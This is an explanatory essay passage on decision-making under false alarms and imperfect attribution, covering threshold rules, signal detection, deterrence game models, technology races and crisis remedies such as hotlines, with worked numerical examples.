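*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 conflict in the Middle East instead of on invented countries and rules. The models had to judge events using only the information available at each point. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones that involved several actors. They first predicted rapid containment and later described a wider and more exhausting conflict. The study kept the answers from each stage, so researchers can check the models' reasoning against later events, whereas for Petrov's reasoning they have to rely on his memory.

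## Can curing one of these failures make another worse?

How sure a government should be before it answers an alarm depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real threat, and p the probability that the threat is real. Acting costs (1 − p)C on average and waiting costs pM, so acting is better when

p > C / (C + M)

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces their version of the rule to Pauker and Kassirer. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, the rule compares the regret of withholding a treatment the patient needed with the regret of giving a harmful one. A doctor who would regret withholding treatment much more should treat on weaker evidence.

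Suppose tension has raised the chance of an attack on North to 1% on any given night. North's radar now raises an alarm in 90% of attacks and on 5% of quiet nights. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is 18, so an alarm raises the odds of an attack from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Suppose also that a false response does 10 units of harm. If a missed attack does 30, the threshold for responding is 10/40, or 25%, and North should wait. If a missed attack does 100, the threshold is about 9%, and North should respond.

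In 10,000 nights there will be about 100 attacks. If North responds to every alarm, it responds to 90 attacks and 495 false alarms. Suppose North lowers the radar's alarm threshold, so that it detects 98% of attacks but sounds on 15% of quiet nights. North then misses eight fewer attacks and makes 990 more false responses, which is worthwhile only if a missed attack is at least 124 times as bad as a false response. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to tell two states apart from her readiness to report one of them. A lower threshold changes only the readiness, so it reduces missed attacks but increases false responses.

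South may also mistake North's false response for preparation to attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that South then attacks, causing North a loss of 100. The expected loss from a false response rises from 10 to 20, and the threshold for responding rises from 9% to 17%. North should now wait after an alarm that would otherwise have justified a response. A government that ignores this effect will respond too readily and alarm its neighbour more often.

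### When false alarms invite attacks

North's radar can't change the 1% chance of an attack in this example, but a real opponent may decide whether to attack by considering how North will respond. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study this in a *deterrence game*. South moves first and would like to attack if it could get away with it. North wants to retaliate against an attack and keep the peace otherwise. With North's payoffs as in the earlier games and illustrative ones for South, the table shows South's first:

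| | North peaceful | North retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| **South peaceful** | 1, 1 | −1, 0.5 |
| **South attacks** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both sides know these payoffs, so there is no mistrust. If North saw South's act perfectly, South would keep the peace, because an attack would bring retaliation and earn South 0. But North misreads a peaceful act as an attack with probability π.

Neither side can now follow a fixed plan. If South never attacked, North would know every alarm was false and ignore it, so South could attack safely. If South always attacked, North would always retaliate, and South would do better to keep the peace. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

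North's threshold is one third, as in the security dilemma. Let a be the probability that South attacks. After an alarm, the odds of a real attack are a to (1 − a)π, and North is indifferent when these odds are one to two:

a / (1 − a) = π / 2

Let r be the probability that North retaliates after an alarm. An attack earns South 1.5(1 − r) on average and peace earns it 1 − 2πr. These are equal when

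r = 0.5 / (1.5 − 2π)

| Chance of misreading a peaceful act (π) | South attacks | North retaliates after an alarm | Encounters in which North retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 36% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 38% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 45% | 12.4% |

More false alarms lead to both more attacks and more retaliation. They make each alarm weaker evidence of an attack, so North is willing to retaliate only if real attacks become more common. They also make peace less rewarding for South, which may suffer retaliation even if it doesn't attack, so North has to retaliate more often to keep an attack from being South's better choice. At every error rate in the table, two thirds of the retaliation hits a South that has kept the peace. In the security dilemma, two peaceful countries could be safer if they ignored a very unreliable alarm, but here ignoring it would invite an attack.

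South's attack rate depends only on North's payoffs. With π at 5%, raising South's gain from an unanswered attack from 1.5 to 2 leaves its attack rate at 2.4% but increases the share of alarms after which North retaliates from 36% to 53%. George Tsebelis used the same reasoning in 1989 to argue that heavier fines would make the police less active without reducing crime. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that this extreme result requires police effort to respond without limit to small changes in the crime rate. If the response is weaker, heavier fines reduce both crime and policing.

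### Better evidence, more attacks

In the model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), cutting false alarms always strengthens deterrence, but other improvements in the evidence can weaken it. In the paper's example, a defender's computers raise an alarm in three quarters of cyberattacks and in a quarter of cases without an attack. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure of an attack. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks a quarter of the time and the defender retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

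The defender's analysts then discover a piece of code that only this attacker uses and that appears in a quarter of all attacks. An alarm with the code is now proof, but an alarm without it is weaker evidence than before, because a real attack might have revealed the code. The likelihood ratio of an alarm without the code falls from 3 to 2, which lowers the defender's belief from 50% to 40%. If the defender stopped answering such alarms, the attacker would face retaliation only one time in four, too seldom to deter it. Attacks therefore become more frequent until the attacker attacks a third of the time, when an alarm without the code again makes the defender 50% sure.

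The defender is worse off if attacks do enough damage to outweigh the benefit of its more accurate retaliation. The result also requires the attacker to know at least roughly about the discovery, because extra evidence that the defender could keep secret could only help it.

### Hiding behind another suspect

With several possible attackers, a defender also has to work out whom to blame. If one of them becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every attack and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often.

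Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can make this worse. Suppose either South or a third country, East, may get a chance to attack North, and the two are equally likely to get it. South takes 80% of its chances and East takes 50%. Two thirds of South's attacks raise an alarm that points to South, and the rest go unnoticed. East's attacks are equally likely to point to East, point to South or go unnoticed. There are no false alarms, and North retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. North is 76% sure that South attacked when an alarm points to South, and certain that East did when one points to East, so it retaliates in both cases.

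North then improves its sensors and notices all of South's attacks, but those it used to miss now look like East's. Because an alarm that points to East is only 38% likely to be right, North stops retaliating against East. East can now attack at every opportunity, so North's confidence in alarms that point to South falls to 62%. North stops retaliating against South too, and both neighbours end up attacking whenever they can. North would have been better off missing some of South's attacks than blaming East for them.

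Attackers do try to hide this way. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Investigators can also blame the wrong party when there is no such trick. In 1998, American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

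### Should rivals know how far apart they are?

Information about a rival's strength can also be dangerous when two states race to develop a powerful technology, such as a new biological weapon or an advanced AI system. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which each state decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner uses the technology, and the less performance it gave up for safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

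Suppose the state with the higher performance always wins, and a safe victory by the rival is worth only a tenth as much as one's own. Capability is measured so that complete safety costs one unit of performance. Each state knows that its rival's capability is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Their model then gives the following chances of disaster:

| Capabilities of the two states | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
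|---|---|---|
| 1.50 and 1.41 | 21% | 90% |
| 1.00 and 0.10 | 47% | 0% |

When rivals learn that they are nearly level, they cut safety drastically to get ahead. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can maintain complete safety and still stay ahead.

Which effect is larger on average depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is riskier only if a lead of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 65% or more. If the same lead helps less because luck matters more, openness is safer.

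They find both effects in history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik, which publicly showed Soviet progress, led President Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme, which was close behind. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, since other motives could explain the same decisions.

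### Remedies and their side effects

A public announcement can get a hesitant group to act together, but if it is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake. Forgiving a first bad signal can prevent a feud, but it also gives cheats an opening. Practical remedies for crises have similar side effects:

| Remedy | Failure it treats | Failure it may feed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct line | escalation after a misread act | misplaced trust, greater risk-taking |
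| Independent second source | response to a false alarm | inaction when one source misses an attack |
| Mediator | escalation out of fear | more fear, if the third party is hostile |
| Compulsory delay | hasty escalation | paralysis during a real attack |
| Automatic trigger | hesitation | escalation after a false alarm |
| Advance commitment | attacks that rely on the defender's hesitation | retaliation against the innocent |

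The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first nuclear hotline in 1963, and Moscow soon had similar lines to Paris and London, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications Nuclear States* (2024). A hotline lets a government ask about a suspicious act or admit an accident. Each side can also learn how the other has read its acts, which can prevent the private misreadings that lead to a conflict trap. But a denial may be weak evidence. If South always denies an attack when it is innocent and denies it 80% of the time when it is guilty, a denial lowers North's estimate that South is guilty only from 15% to 13%, which is still above the 9% threshold.

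There is little evidence that hotlines prevent wars. *Crisis communications between superpowers*, written about 27 years after the first hotline opened, credits them with helping to deter war, but it relies on earlier literature and the views of military and civilian leaders. Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a self-described shallow investigation, finds a clear rationale for hotlines but little empirical evidence, and is very uncertain about their effect. Simon and Simon, in a case study of the Moscow–Washington line under Carter and Brezhnev, call the scholarly literature scant and mostly descriptive or prescriptive. Hotlines also require both sides to be willing to use them. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, expect little practical effect from the latest American announcement of military crisis channels with China. Their title suggests that a safety device may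 also encourage people to take more risks.

The case for an independent second source is stronger. If North had a second radar of the same quality and responded only when both gave an alarm, it would make about 25 false responses in 10,000 nights instead of 495, but it would miss 19 attacks instead of 10. Two alarms would justify 77% confidence, enough to act even when the loss from a missed attack is only 30, so the second radar can reduce both hesitation and false responses. But if half of each radar's false alarms came from something that set off both, such as a flock of geese, two alarms would justify only 24% confidence. Requiring both alarms also helps an attacker who can evade one of the radars. During the false American warning of 1979, a separate source worked as intended, but we can't tell from one case how often that would happen.

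A second reading takes time, which is the main argument for compulsory delay. If a missed attack counts as a loss of 100, North loses 8.5 on average by acting on the first alarm. If it waits for the second radar, it loses about 2 on average, plus any damage the delay allows in a real attack. North should wait unless that damage would exceed about 47. A delay that brings no new evidence only gives the attacker time. An opponent who knows about a fixed delay also has more to gain from striking first. President Johnson's air strikes in 1964 showed that time alone is not enough.

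A third party can calm a dispute or inflame it, depending on the kind of conflict. Baliga and Sjöström (2017) summarise their earlier models of this in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*. In a security dilemma, talks between the opponents can restore trust, but messages from a hawkish outsider can set off a spiral of fear. In a contest like the one over the empty valley, a hawkish outsider cannot set off such a spiral, and a peaceful one can prevent a war by persuading one side to back down. A mediator who misjudges the conflict may therefore give the wrong advice. These results come from theory rather than the record of actual mediation.

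Automatic triggers remove hesitation, but also the chance to notice an error. A trigger tied to North's single radar would fire on about 18 quiet nights a year. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a more promising use, against a rival who takes a little more territory each time. A fixed line can restrain such a rival if ordinary behaviour rarely seems to cross it but a slightly larger claim is much more likely to. Both sides must also see the same signal and care enough about their future relations. If signals are private or noisy, a tripwire can therefore fail or start a needless conflict.

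A government can instead commit itself in advance to a rate of retaliation. In the deterrence game with π at 5%, if North could bind itself to retaliate after slightly more than 36% of alarms, South would never attack, and North would retaliate in 1.8% of encounters instead of 2.6%. But all of this retaliation would hit a South that had not attacked. Knowing this, North would be tempted to break its commitment, like a firm that has to start a price war although nobody has cheated.

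Baliga and colleagues find that when there are several possible attackers, a defender's best commitment about when to retaliate makes all of them attack less. It may call for less retaliation when blame is especially uncertain, and does not call for more after every signal. Threats have more effect on rivals whose attacks are easy to identify or who are close to deciding against an attack, so a defender should not simply threaten its most aggressive rivals.

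Giving the defender a milder weapon can also backfire. A defender unsure whom to blame may use it instead of a harsher one, leaving attackers with less to fear. A more destructive weapon always improves deterrence in the model, but Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections, such as the danger of normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons. They support their account with examples of cyberattacks but do not measure the effect of any actual retaliation policy.
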